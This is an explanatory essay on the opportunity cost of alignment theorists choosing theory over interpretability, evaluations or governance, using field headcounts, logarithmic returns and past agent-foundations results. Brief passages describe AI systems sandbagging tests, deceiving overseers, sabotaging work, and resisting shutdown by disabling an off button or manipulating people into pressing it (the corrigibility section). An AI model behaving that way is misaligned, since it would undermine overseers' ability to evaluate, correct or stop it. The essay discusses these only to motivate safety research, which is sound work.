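# The opportunity cost of putting scarce alignment researchers into theory

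## What are the four kinds of work, and how many people do each?

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend, even when it has become more capable than the people overseeing it. It is part of a wider field, AI safety, which also includes testing AI systems for dangerous abilities and working on the rules that companies and governments should follow. AI safety probably has a few thousand people at most, and fewer are trained as research mathematicians, theoretical computer scientists or theoretical physicists. These people (called "theorists" below, whatever they work on) are the obvious candidates to build a mathematical theory of alignment. Most of them could also do experimental or policy work that the field wants, and taking up theory leaves them less time for it.

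Suppose a mathematician in the second year of a postdoc, with a few good papers in probability theory, has decided to work on alignment and has four offers. One is from a group of five people to work on agent foundations. The others are from an AI company for interpretability, a government institute for evaluations, and a think tank for governance. Pay and location do not settle the choice, and the postdoc wants to do the most good.

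### What each job involves

Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical work on the nature of agents, goals, optimization and self-modification, intended to help align very capable AI. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a yearly catalogue of research agendas, describes the plan as understanding agents in terms that do not depend on their physical make-up, finding out what alignment requires and what is impossible, and eventually designing systems that stay safe when they reason about themselves. One problem in the area, called tiling agents, concerns AI systems that can rewrite their own code or build a successor. Such a system cannot foresee everything the new version will do, so researchers try to find the conditions under which the new version will keep the old one's goals.

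The postdoc would spend much of a week proposing a definition, working through a small example by hand, finding that the definition includes something that is plainly not an agent, and starting again. Researchers call this deconfusion, which means replacing vague ideas about a problem with concepts clear enough to reason with. This work might produce a theorem, or a post on the Alignment Forum (a website for technical discussion of alignment) explaining why a promising idea fails. No experiment can settle whether a definition was the right one, and months can go by without a result that an outsider would recognize.

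In interpretability, feedback comes much faster. Researchers there work out what a trained neural network computes from its internals. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the network's outputs are good, but the developers do not know what procedure those numbers implement. One common method, sparse coding, re-expresses the network's internal activity as a combination of a few "features", each of which ideally corresponds to a single recognizable concept. In reverse engineering, researchers go further and try to trace how the network's components work together, then alter a component to check whether the output changes as predicted. The postdoc would write code most days. They might spend a week on how a language model adds two numbers, recording its internal activity on a few thousand prompts, guessing at the mechanism, and then deliberately breaking that mechanism to test the guess.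 The guess often proves wrong within days. Researchers ultimately hope to build tools that would let a developer detect, for instance, that a model is lying.

Evaluations are tests that measure what an AI system can do or tends to do. The research group METR, for example, measures how long and complex a task an AI system can complete on its own. Other groups test whether a model could copy itself onto new computers, help someone make a biological weapon, or deceive its overseers. AI companies and regulators need the results to decide what precautions a model already requires. Much of the work is careful engineering. The postdoc would build a task, run a model on it many times, and read the logs to find out why it failed. The model may lack the ability, the task may have a bug, or the model may have recognized the test and deliberately done badly, which researchers call sandbagging. The work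 also involves substantial statistics and deadlines set by model releases.

Governance is work on the laws, agreements, institutions and verification methods that constrain AI development. Some of it is conventional policy work, such as writing memos on a draft bill, advising a standards body, or reporting on what a company should disclose before it releases a model. A mathematician might well work on more technical problems, such as how two governments that agreed to cap the size of AI training runs could check each other's data centres without learning each other's secrets. That problem is partly about cryptography and chip design. Governance involves more meetings than the other kinds of work, and much of the writing is for officials with little time and no technical background. American policy jobs often require living in or near Washington, and European ones in or near Brussels. Some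 government posts are open only to citizens or to people with a security clearance.

The opportunity cost of a choice is the value of the best alternative given up. If the postdoc joins the agent foundations group and would otherwise have gone into interpretability, the opportunity cost is the value of the interpretability work they would have done. The evaluations and governance jobs don't add to it, because one person could not have taken all of them.

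Fields should be compared by marginal value, meaning what one more person adds given those already there. An important field can gain little from another recruit if two hundred people are already working on its best problems. A field can also be so small that a newcomer has nobody to learn from. Estimating marginal value therefore starts with counting the people in each field. They are usually counted in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two researchers who each spend half their week on a subject make one FTE.

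### How many people work in each field

The most useful public headcount for this purpose is McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which assigns each organization a single category and estimates its FTEs, so readers can total the FTEs in each category. In September 2025 it listed 604 active FTEs in technical work and about 500 in non-technical work such as policy, advocacy and forecasting. For each estimate, McAleese checked the organization's team page, LinkedIn and published output, then made "an intuitive guess".

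Agent foundations has 8 FTEs: five at Dovetail Research, two at CORAL and one at Orthogonal. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had ten before its agent foundations work ended in 2024. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is the only organisation in a separate category, "theoretical AI safety research", and adds four more. ARC's researchers try to define mathematically what counts as an explanation of a neural network's behaviour, so that they can predict rare and extreme outputs without waiting for them to turn up in testing. The two categories total 12 people working on theory, or 2 percent of the technical total.

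Interpretability has 122 people, including 40 at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and 29 at the start-up Goodfire. Evaluations has 100, all at three organizations: 50 at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), 31 at METR and 19 at Apollo Research. The rows labelled governance add up to 223 people, with the largest group, 50, at the European AI Office. On these figures, the postdoc would increase the number of people in theory by about 8 percent, in evaluations by 1 percent, in interpretability by 0.8 percent, or in governance by less than half a percent.

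The figure of twelve is crude because it relies on one label per organization. All 40 of Anthropic's people fall under interpretability, although Arb Research lists thirteen safety teams at the company, including teams for evaluations and control. The 50 people at AISI fall under evaluations, but some of its researchers try to prove that methods of supervising AI would work given enough resources, a line of work that Arb Research puts at 5 to 10 FTEs. Some theory is also labeled interpretability. Timaeus, with eight people, studies how networks change during training using singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that combines algebraic geometry and statistics. Simplex, with two, uses ideas from physics to predict the geometry of a network's internal representations.

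The boundary is blurred from the other side too. *PSA*, a June 2026 forum post, claims in its title that almost nobody is directly working on superintelligent alignment, and it includes ARC among the few groups that are. One commenter replied that ARC's programme is itself an ambitious, speculative version of interpretability.

Counting every doubtful case as theory adds Timaeus, Simplex and ten of AISI's staff, which raises the number of people in theory from 12 to 32 and lowers the number in interpretability to 112. Also removing everyone at Anthropic from interpretability would go much too far, since the company has a well-known interpretability team, but it would still leave 72 people, more than twice as many as in theory.

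People without an organization are a bigger problem for the estimate, because a disproportionate number of them seem to work on agent foundations. The researchers Arb Research lists under agent foundations and natural abstractions (a neighbouring agenda on how minds form concepts) include Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, John Wentworth and David Lorell. None of them has their own row in McAleese's table, though two other solo researchers do. Google DeepMind, which has people on agent foundations according to *PSA*, appears in the table only as 30 FTEs of miscellaneous technical research. Adding ten missing people would nearly double the count for theory but barely change the count for interpretability.

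Ordinary errors in the table can be as large as its count for theory. The copy of McAleese's post on the Effective Altruism Forum lists the research group Apart Research twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in the other. A reader noticed, and the corrected version has one row of 30, which removed 20 FTEs, more than the total for theory.

Commenters also pointed out that McAleese counts only people at AI safety organizations, which leaves out academics who do the same work in university departments. Another reader noticed that each revision had raised the figures for past years, and suggested that the current total might be too low by 50 to 100 percent. McAleese attributed part of the revisions to a simpler model of how organizations grow.

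The governance figure is the least reliable of the four. It may be too high in places. The non-technical table lists 25 FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a researcher there guessed that perhaps a quarter of them work on risks from very advanced AI. The researcher expected the same of other broad institutes, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, which has 15 of the 223 FTEs. The figure may also be too low elsewhere, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind have governance rows but Anthropic has none.

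Arb Research counts people by research agenda rather than by employer. This avoids the problem with Anthropic, but the same person can appear under several agendas, so the figures do not add up to a total. They are also rough, because the reviewers spent about two hours on each entry, but the differences between agendas are large. Reverse engineering has an estimated 100 to 200 FTEs and sparse coding has 50 to 100. Capability evaluations and red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to see what they can make it do, each have more than 100. No theory agenda has an estimate above 10. The learning-theoretic agenda, an attempt at a mathematical theory of agents that would cover both humans and AI systems, has 3.

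Agent foundations proper has no estimate. The upper estimates for the eight other theory agendas add up to 73, but that sum counts some people more than once. Comparing it with McAleese's 12, and allowing for independent researchers, suggests that a few dozen people do alignment theory of any kind. The review leaves out policy, so it can't be used to estimate how many people work on governance.

### What the conference papers show

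Counting publications is a way to check the headcounts without guessing who works where. Three large machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accepted 55,794 papers between 2019 and the summer of 2026. A language model read every title and abstract and classed 2,328 papers, or 4.2 percent, as AI safety. The number of safety papers per year rose from 9 in 2019 to 999 in 2026, not counting that year's NeurIPS. Of the 2,328, 657 are on interpretability, 55 on dangerous-capability evaluations, 27 on agent foundations and 26 on policy and governance. The ratio of interpretability to agent foundations is about 24 to 1 in these papers and about 15 to 1 in McAleese's headcount.

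Conferences suit some kinds of work much better than others. Much of the work on agent foundations appears as posts on the Alignment Forum and its sister site LessWrong, governance researchers write reports and law articles, and organizations such as METR publish many of their results themselves. Much AI control research, which looks for ways to get useful work out of a model that may be trying to sabotage it, also appears outside conferences. The conferences accepted 9 papers on control in eight years, while Arb Research lists 22 outputs from a single year.

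The category for evaluations is also narrow, since red-teaming has a separate 286 papers and scheming and deception another 34. A classifier given only an abstract will sometimes misclassify general work on explaining neural networks as safety research, which would inflate the figure for interpretability. The 657 and the 27 are informative about where academic machine learning researchers have put their effort, but McAleese's guesses are a better measure of how many people work on each subject.

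Based on their full texts, about 600 of the papers have a confirmed link to a known safety organization or funder. Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder now named Coefficient Giving, appears in the acknowledgments of 120 papers, followed by the Long-Term Future Fund with 10 and the Future of Life Institute with 8. The share of papers with a confirmed link fell from 5 of 9 in 2019 to 150 of 954 in 2026, so most safety papers at these conferences now come from people outside the organizations that specialize in safety. Interpretability, the largest subject, probably gets many papers from these people. Agent foundations cannot be getting many, at least at these venues, since it has only 27 papers in total over eight years.

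| Field | FTEs in September 2025, McAleese | FTEs in the largest agendas, Arb Research | Papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 8 (12 with ARC) | no estimate; at most 10 for any other theory agenda | 27 |
| Interpretability | 122 | 100–200 (reverse engineering) | 657 |
| Evaluations | 100 | over 100 (capability evaluations) | 55 (dangerous capabilities only) |
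| Governance | 223 | outside the review's scope | 26 |

### Newer totals

More recent figures exist, but none divides the field this way. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg column from March, estimated that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, gives the count as roughly 373 of more than 11,000 staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent. About 200 of the 373 are at OpenAI, where McAleese counted 15 technical FTEs six months earlier. Most of that gap probably comes from different definitions rather than hiring. McAleese tried to include only teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability, while Mentat complains that the newer count leaves "safety" undefined.

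Estimates for the whole field vary for the same reason. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, part of a career guide, estimates that "probably around 1,000" people work on AI alignment and control. Benjamin Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours, has said that thousands of people work on misalignment, not tens of thousands.

The widest disagreement is over what counts as alignment. *PSA* limits the term to direct attempts to align superintelligent AI, and names only ARC, a newly announced group called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind, and scattered individuals at universities or on their own. One reply estimated that a few hundred people do "direct alignment work", because it included research on current models that may carry over to stronger ones, such as mechanistic interpretability. Of the postdoc's four offers, the agent foundations job is probably the only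 one that counts as alignment work under *PSA*'s definition, while the reply's definition also includes the interpretability job.

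## How is the opportunity cost of one researcher worked out?

The headcounts show how crowded each field is. To work out the opportunity cost from them, the postdoc needs to estimate how much less an extra person adds to a large field than to a small one. People usually start by assuming that returns are logarithmic, which means that each doubling of a field's effort adds about as much value as the one before.

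### Why returns might be logarithmic

Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, set out the argument in a series of posts from 2014 and 2015. It considers a single research problem that needs D researcher-years to solve, where nobody knows D even to the nearest factor of ten. D might be 10 or 10,000. With so little information, one can reasonably treat each order of magnitude in the plausible range as equally likely. The chance of solving the problem within z researcher-years is then ln(z/x) / ln(y/x), where x and y are the lowest and highest plausible values of D.

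If x is 10 and y is 10,000, going from 10 to 20 researcher-years adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success, and so does going from 1,000 to 2,000. Judged from the outset, one extra researcher-year adds about 1.4 percentage points after the first 10 and about 0.014 after the first 1,000. In general, the gain from an extra researcher-year is proportional to 1/z.

Cotton-Barratt needs further assumptions for a field, which contains many problems. Their difficulties have to range fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude, harder problems can't be systematically more valuable, and no single discovery can be worth far more than the rest. Researchers who take the easiest problems first will then solve about as many while total effort grows from 10 to 100 as while it grows from 100 to 1,000. If they know nothing about the problems and work on all of them in parallel, the value of extra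 work falls a little more slowly. In one example with 100 problems, it fell by a factor of 1.4 as total effort doubled, whereas logarithmic returns would have halved it. Agent foundations may well violate the assumption about single discoveries, since much of its promise rests on a few large results. In that case the single-problem argument applies instead, and it gives the same logarithmic curve in expectation.

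Some evidence supports the curve. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, found support in data on drug approvals and past research progress, among other things. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, a 2022 forum post, cites mathematicians, who had been proving a roughly constant percentage of conjectures each year while their own numbers grew exponentially.

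### The break-even ratio

Suppose a field has L people and an importance weight W, and its work is worth W·ln(L). One more person of productivity a, where 1 is an average member of the field, adds about aW/L. (For a field of 8 the exact figure is W·ln(9/8), which is 6 percent lower. For a field of 122 the difference is negligible.)

Doubling a field is worth 0.69W whatever its size, so the weight W shows how much good a doubling would do. If theory has a fifth of interpretability's weight, doubling the number of theorists in agent foundations would do a fifth as much good as doubling the number of interpretability researchers. The first doubling takes 8 people and the second takes 122, so theory can be the better choice even with a much smaller weight.

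The postdoc should be indifferent when aW/L is equal in the two fields, which happens when

W_theory / W_interp = (a_interp × L_theory) / (a_theory × L_interp)

With 8 people in agent foundations, 122 in interpretability and equal productivity, the postdoc adds more in theory if theory's weight is more than 8/122, or about 7 percent, of interpretability's. The same calculation gives a threshold of 8 percent against evaluations and just under 4 percent against governance.

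Suppose, purely for illustration, that interpretability has a weight of 100 and theory a weight of 20. The postdoc would then add 20/8 = 2.5 in theory and 100/122 = 0.82 in interpretability. If interpretability is the best alternative, the opportunity cost of choosing theory is 0.82, and theory adds about 1.7 more than interpretability would.

The result depends heavily on the number of theorists. With the broader count of about 30, the break-even rises to 25 percent. On the same weights, the postdoc would then add only 0.67 in theory, less than the 0.82 they would add in interpretability. If there are 8 theorists but the postdoc would be twice as productive in interpretability, the break-even is 13 percent and the opportunity cost doubles to 1.64, which is still less than the 2.5 they would add in theory.

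### Replaceability

So far the postdoc has received full credit for the work they would do. But if they turn down the theory job, the group may hire someone else. If the next candidate would do 80 percent as well, the postdoc adds only 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5 to theory, because that candidate would have produced the other 2.0.

Applying the same discount to both jobs doesn't change the break-even, but applying unequal discounts changes it a great deal. If only the interpretability team has a runner-up who is 80 percent as good, the break-even falls from 7 percent to about 1 percent. If only the theory group has one, it rises to 33 percent.

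The gap between the best candidate and the next depends on how ability is distributed. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) simulates applicants drawn from two distributions. If ability follows a bell curve, as height roughly does, the gap shrinks as more people apply and levels off at around 0.3 standard deviations. If ability is log-normal, with a few people far ahead of everyone else, the gap can keep growing. The top candidate for a popular job can then be harder to replace than the top candidate for an obscure one.

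If the runner-up is 0.3 standard deviations below the winner on the logarithmic scale, their output is about 74 percent of the winner's when the standard deviation on that scale is 1, and 89 percent when it is 0.4. So 80 percent is a reasonable guess, at least if theorists' ability has a long upper tail. 80,000 Hours suspected that academic research has one, but had also seen evidence that output follows a bell curve even in complex jobs such as medicine.

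In the simulation with log-normal ability, the gap between the tenth and eleventh best applicants was only a twentieth of the gap between the first and second. An AI company filling ten interpretability posts at once therefore probably loses less when one candidate declines than a five-person theory group filling a single post.

80,000 Hours used to give replaceability more weight than it does now. Its original example was a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations, most of which another surgeon would have performed instead. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*, the organization apologized for sometimes presenting the idea too simply and worried that it had discouraged people from taking valuable jobs. An employer might find nobody else at the same salary, or only someone much worse. Ben Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown* also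 accepts counterfactual reasoning in general but calls the replaceability consideration "highly suspect".

The simple discount also leaves out what the runner-up does next. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* argues that taking a job frees the other candidate for something else, so people who coordinate should count their combined output. Suppose the runner-up is 80 percent as good as the postdoc at theory and equally good at interpretability. If the postdoc does theory and the runner-up does interpretability, together they add 2.5 + 0.82 = 3.32. With the jobs swapped they add 2.0 + 0.82 = 2.82, so the postdoc should take the theory job. But if the runner-up would leave alignment after losing the theory job, the total with the postdoc in theory is only 2.5, which is less than 2.82, so the postdoc should go into interpretability. The runner-up might also move to a cause that the postdoc thinks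 is unimportant. *Replaceability with differing priorities* points out that someone who takes a contested job may mostly advance the priorities of the person they displaced.

### Comparative advantage

In that example the postdoc and the runner-up were equally good at interpretability. If they aren't, the better theorist may be the wrong person for the theory job. Suppose each would add the following:

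| | Theory | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Postdoc | 10 | 7 |
| Runner-up | 8 | 3 |

The postdoc is better than the runner-up at both jobs, and better at theory than at interpretability. With one post of each kind, putting the postdoc in theory and the runner-up in interpretability yields 10 + 3 = 13, while swapping them yields 7 + 8 = 15. The postdoc should therefore take the interpretability post. The runner-up has a comparative advantage in theory, because the runner-up would lose 5 by moving from theory to interpretability, while the postdoc would lose only 3.

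This depends on there being only one theory post. 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* argues that if two people are choosing between research and outreach, and outreach has room for both, each should do the job they are more productive in. Logarithmic returns alone barely reduce the value of a second recruit. In a field of 8, the second adds 89 percent as much as an equally good first one, so putting both the postdoc and the runner-up in theory would add about 17, more than either way of splitting them. Comparative advantage therefore matters much more when a field has money or supervision for only one more person than when it can take everyone who is good enough.

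Comparative advantage matters only if people respond to each other's choices. If the runner-up will take the interpretability post whatever happens, the postdoc should take the theory post. 80,000 Hours advises people to start from the job where they would do most good if nobody else reacted, then ask hiring managers how good the other candidates are and what they would do if rejected. It also warns against using one's friends as the comparison group. A mathematician who mostly knows other mathematicians can easily think their ability is ordinary, even if it is rare among people who work on alignment. *Comparative advantage in the talent market* goes further and argues that good fit can justify working on a cause one doesn't consider a top priority.

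### Results that arrive too late

A method for aligning AI is worth little if it arrives after developers needed it. The simplest correction is to multiply each field's value by the probability that its results come in time. Suppose this probability is 50 percent for interpretability and 10 percent for theory. With the illustrative weights, the postdoc adds 0.82 × 0.5 = 0.41 in interpretability and 2.5 × 0.1 = 0.25 in theory, which puts interpretability ahead. The break-even rises fivefold, to 33 percent. W must then stand for the value of results that arrive in time, or the calculation discounts for lateness twice.

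The single-problem model can roughly estimate such a probability. Suppose theorists have put 100 researcher-years into a problem that could take up to 10,000, and ten people will keep working on it until a deadline ten years away. The total will reach 200 researcher-years, and the chance that this is enough is ln(2)/ln(100), or 15 percent. If the deadline is five years away, the chance is 9 percent.

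All these corrections multiply, so together they can outweigh the headcounts:

| Assumptions | Weight theory needs, relative to interpretability |
|---|---|
| 8 theorists, everything else equal | 7% |
| 8 theorists; only the interpretability job has a runner-up 80% as good | 1% |
| 8 theorists; postdoc twice as productive in interpretability | 13% |
| 30 theorists, everything else equal | 25% |
| 8 theorists; only the theory job has a runner-up 80% as good | 33% |
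| 8 theorists; interpretability five times as likely to be in time | 33% |
| 30 theorists; postdoc twice as productive in interpretability, which is also five times as likely to be in time | 246% |

A person could reasonably hold any of these sets of assumptions. Under the last set, the postdoc should choose theory only if it matters more than twice as much as interpretability.

### Where the model is weakest

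The logarithmic curve is least reliable in very small fields, and one of the fields here has only eight people. As L approaches zero, ln(L) goes to minus infinity, so the first person in any field would add infinite value. Cotton-Barratt warned that the approximation can break down near the beginning or end of a field. A commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* gave the example of COVID-19 vaccines, where raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, but raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion could have achieved a great deal. Another commenter argued that a field may be empty because nobody has found a way in. This is a real worry for alignment theory. A third commenter quoted Rob Bensinger as saying that MIRI saw no promising angle of attack on the core problem.

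Studies of university research suggest that the first few people in a group may add less than those who join later. Kenna and Berche (2010), in *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*, modelled a group's output as what its members produce alone plus a bonus for every pair who can work together. If each person produces 1 alone and each pair adds 0.2, the second member adds 1.2 and the sixth adds 2. Once a group is too large for everyone to work with everyone else, it splits into subgroups, and output per head rises more slowly or stops rising. Kenna and Berche used official assessments of British research to estimate this breakpoint at about 12.5 people for applied mathematics, a category that includes some theoretical physics. They define critical mass as half the breakpoint, or about 6. An extra researcher adds more to the discipline by joining a large group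 than by joining one below critical mass.

This contradicts the logarithmic model in the postdoc's case, because all three agent foundations groups have fewer than 6 people. But Berche, Holovatch and colleagues (2015), in *Academic research groups*, found no breakpoint for pure mathematics and put its critical mass at one or two people. They also stress that nothing dramatic happens when a group passes the threshold. Agent foundations resembles both kinds of mathematics in some ways, and its researchers can talk to people outside their own group. I would not dismiss a field of eight on this evidence, but it weakens the claim that such a field gains more from a newcomer than a large one does.

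The steepness of the curve is a guess too. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* describes a family of curves in which the value of an extra unit falls as 1/L^η, with logarithmic returns when η is 1. Open Philanthropy has used an η of 0.375 for money given through GiveWell, a charity evaluator, which would raise the 7 percent break-even to 36 percent. In the comments on that post, Cotton-Barratt still leaned towards logarithmic assumptions for finding breakthroughs, but thought the post's approach might suit funding research, since there is always plenty of mediocre research to pay for.

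L also weights everyone in a field equally. If two of the eight theorists each do five times as much as any of the other six, the field has the equivalent of 16 ordinary members, and the break-even for another ordinary recruit doubles to 13 percent. The single-problem model also depends on all the effort so far, but a current headcount leaves out past work. If theory has had 12 people for 15 years, it has accumulated 180 researcher-years. If interpretability grew to its present 122 people at 21 percent a year, the rate that *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives for technical AI safety as a whole, it has accumulated about 700. With those totals, the break-even is 26 percent.

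*Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) derives a formula that uses current effort, but it assumes that effort grows at a steady rate. Agent foundations, which lost its largest group in 2024, doesn't fit that assumption. The formula still shows what goes into W, which equals pB / ln(y/z). Here B is the yearly benefit of a solution, p is the chance of finding one by the time total effort reaches y, and z is the effort so far. For nuclear fusion, Cotton-Barratt guessed at $5 billion of spending a year, a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, and an even chance of success by the time spending reached 100 times the total so far. These guesses gave $22 of benefit for each extra dollar.

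Nobody has measured B or p for a theory of agents, so W is a judgement, whereas economists can at least estimate what cheap energy is worth. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, a 2025 post on back-of-the-envelope comparisons between causes, warns of "conclusion-laundering", in which an author's opinions are restated as numbers without adding information. The break-even ratio reduces this risk a little, because the postdoc only has to judge whether theory's weight is above or below a threshold.

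The post also describes an easy mistake, which is to set theory's weight by the value of solving alignment but count only the eight people whose employers carry the label "agent foundations". That makes the field look both very important and almost empty. If W covers all of alignment, L has to include everyone whose work helps to solve it. Keeping L at 8 means limiting W to what agent foundations could itself contribute, which might be a small part of the problem even with unlimited staff.

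Finally, aW/L is never negative, so it leaves out the harm that some work does. A better understanding of neural networks or of agents could help companies build more capable AI sooner, leaving less time to make it safe. Suppose each interpretability researcher does 0.3 units of harm this way. The postdoc's net contribution to interpretability falls from 0.82 to 0.52, and theory's break-even falls to about 4 percent if theory does no such harm. The benefit of an extra person shrinks as a field grows, but the harm may not, so a field can grow large enough that another recruit makes things worse. With a weight of 100 and harm of 0.3 per person, this happens beyond about 333 people. Governance work can also do harm. According to another commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range*, Luke Muehlhauser said that almost all the AI governance interventions he looked into were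 as likely to be net negative as net positive.

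## What has agent foundations produced, and what could one more theorist add?

How much weight to give theory is a judgement, but the postdoc can base it on what the field has produced. The field has few major results, so the postdoc can check how many people each of the main ones took, how long they needed, and who has used it since.

### Logical induction

Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for uncertainty about mathematics. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that follows from the rules of arithmetic, so a perfect Bayesian reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. But a person or computer that hasn't worked out the digit should put the chance at about 10 percent. An AI system that reasons about its own code, or its successor's, will often face questions like this, whose answers follow from what it knows but take too long to compute.

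*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and improves these probabilities over time. The paper treats each statement as a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, and its probability as the share's price. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy and a limit on losses can make unlimited profits at the reasoner's prices.

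Many desirable properties follow from this condition. Suppose the price of a share kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents forever. A trader who never held more than one share could buy at every low and sell at every high, earning 20 cents each time. The condition rules this out, so the price has to settle. A statement about its own price, such as "my price today is below 50 cents", has no stable price if traders can switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, so Garrabrant and colleagues require trades to change continuously with the price.

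Logical induction took about three years to develop. Garrabrant traces the work to June 2013 in *History of the Development of Logical Induction*. That December, Garrabrant described a proposal to Abram Demski, an acquaintance from a local meet-up. Demski was almost the only other person trying to solve the problem, and he already had a better proposal. They later gave up on the first idea. Garrabrant then looked for an algorithm that would give the right odds on statements that look random, and the group failed for about six months before finding an ugly one. The main insight came on a walk to work in February 2016, two months after Garrabrant had joined MIRI full time. Garrabrant and Jessica Taylor worked out the core of the proof that day, and the team spent six months tidying the theory. The whole result probably took fewer than ten researcher-years, because much of the earlier work was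 part-time.

MIRI's leadership had named five big open problems and hoped for serious progress on at least one within five years. It counted logical induction as serious progress on two, perhaps three. MIRI (2016) reports that the outside blogs Shtetl-Optimized and n-Category Café discussed the logical induction paper. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) builds on the paper and calls it the "crown jewel" of research on logical uncertainty. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey written to recruit mathematicians, suggests an AI agent could use logical induction to estimate whether another program will cooperate before finding a proof either way.

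These users are mostly other theorists. Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that logical inductors were not meant for practical use, and the algorithm is far too slow for it. It also can't direct its computation at the question someone needs answered, and it doesn't make decisions. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) addresses decisions with a theory of rational choice for agents that can't work out every logical consequence of what they know.

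### The shutdown problem

An AI system with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't pursue the goal once it is off. A system is corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown. Corrigibility is part of the broader task of designing agents that tolerate human error, which the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* lists as one of its three challenges.

Suppose an agent expects 100 points for finishing its task, and its designers award 10 points for shutting down when someone presses a button. The agent does better by disabling the button. If the designers raise the award to 200, it does better by getting someone to press the button. An approach called utility indifference sets the award at exactly 100, which removes both incentives. But the agent then gains nothing from keeping the button in working order, so it won't give up even one point to repair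 it or to give its successor a button.

Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong set out the problem in a 2015 paper, *Corrigibility*. They found no proposal that met all their requirements, so their main contribution was a precise statement of the difficulty. It still spread further among AI researchers than MIRI's work on idealized reasoning did. Researchers at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI wrote papers on corrigibility, and the philosopher Elliott Thornley later proved theorems about when the difficulty arises. Thornley and colleagues also trained small simulated agents to be neutral about how long they keep running. Four people gave others a clear question to work on for a decade, but this work has not yet produced a shutdown method for a frontier model.

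### Natural latents and world-models

Some theorists worry that an AI system might think in concepts that people cannot translate into their own. If so, nobody could identify the part of the system that represents what its users want. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) study this problem with two imaginary agents, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about the same observations but explain them with different hidden variables. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be certain that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever variables Bob uses.

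Their example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Given the temperature, the details of one chunk of gas carry no further information about a distant chunk. Either chunk alone is also enough to work out the temperature. Wentworth and Lorell call the first condition mediation and the second redundancy, and they call a variable that meets both a natural latent. Bob's variables have to account for everything the two chunks share, including the temperature, so Bob's variables must determine it.

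The converse has a short proof. Bob could use the complete state of either chunk as his hidden variable. Alice's variable has to be a function of Bob's in both cases, so it must be recoverable from each chunk alone, which is redundancy. If the conditions hold only approximately, so do the results. But natural latents don't always exist, and the theorem doesn't guarantee one for something like "what the user wants".

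Wentworth had been writing about the underlying idea since at least 2021, and two people produced the paper after more than four years of work on the agenda. The paper is too recent to have had much influence. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation approaches the same question differently, and Levine presents both to mathematicians as starting points. Wentworth and Lorell point to evidence that different neural networks converge on similar internal representations. Experimenters found that evidence without using the theorem, so it supports the theorem's motivation but doesn't show that the theorem is useful.

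In a related result, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind proved that an agent which performs well across enough changes to its environment must behave as if it had a causal model of that environment, and that an observer can extract the model from the agent's choices. Levine illustrates the method with an agent choosing between two treatments. Treatment A cures 80 percent of patients who have a hidden factor and nobody without it, while B cures 40 percent of everyone. As an experimenter gradually raises the share of patients with the factor, a well-informed agent switches from B to A at 50 percent. An agent that switches at 60 percent must have different beliefs about the treatments, and the switching point gives one equation for those beliefs. The experimenter can recover the whole model by running many such experiments.

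The theorem assumes that the observer knows what the agent is trying to achieve, and that the agent's decision does not change the environmental factors that affect its score. In a follow-up, Richens, Everitt and David Abel covered agents that pursue chains of sub-goals. The error in the extracted model shrinks with the square root of the chain's length, so quadrupling the length roughly halves the error. Neither result shows whether or where a neural network stores the model, so interpretability researchers would still have to look for it. Dovetail Research studies the related question of whether a system that reliably behaves like an agent must also have the internal structure of one.

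### The learning-theoretic agenda

Proofs that a learning system will perform well usually assume that one of its hypotheses describes the world correctly. An agent that is part of the world can't meet this assumption, because a complete model of the world would have to include the agent and the model itself. Vanessa Kosoy, who founded CORAL, and Alexander Appel have been developing an alternative called infra-Bayesianism since 2020.

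In their theory, a hypothesis can be incomplete. Suppose an agent sees a long string of zeros and ones in which every odd-numbered digit is 0 and the others follow a pattern too complicated for it to learn. The agent can adopt the hypothesis "odd digits are 0, and the rest could be anything". Mathematically, the hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent chooses the policy with the best expected result under the worst distribution in the set. This lets the agent benefit from the part of the world it understands while preparing for the worst in the rest.

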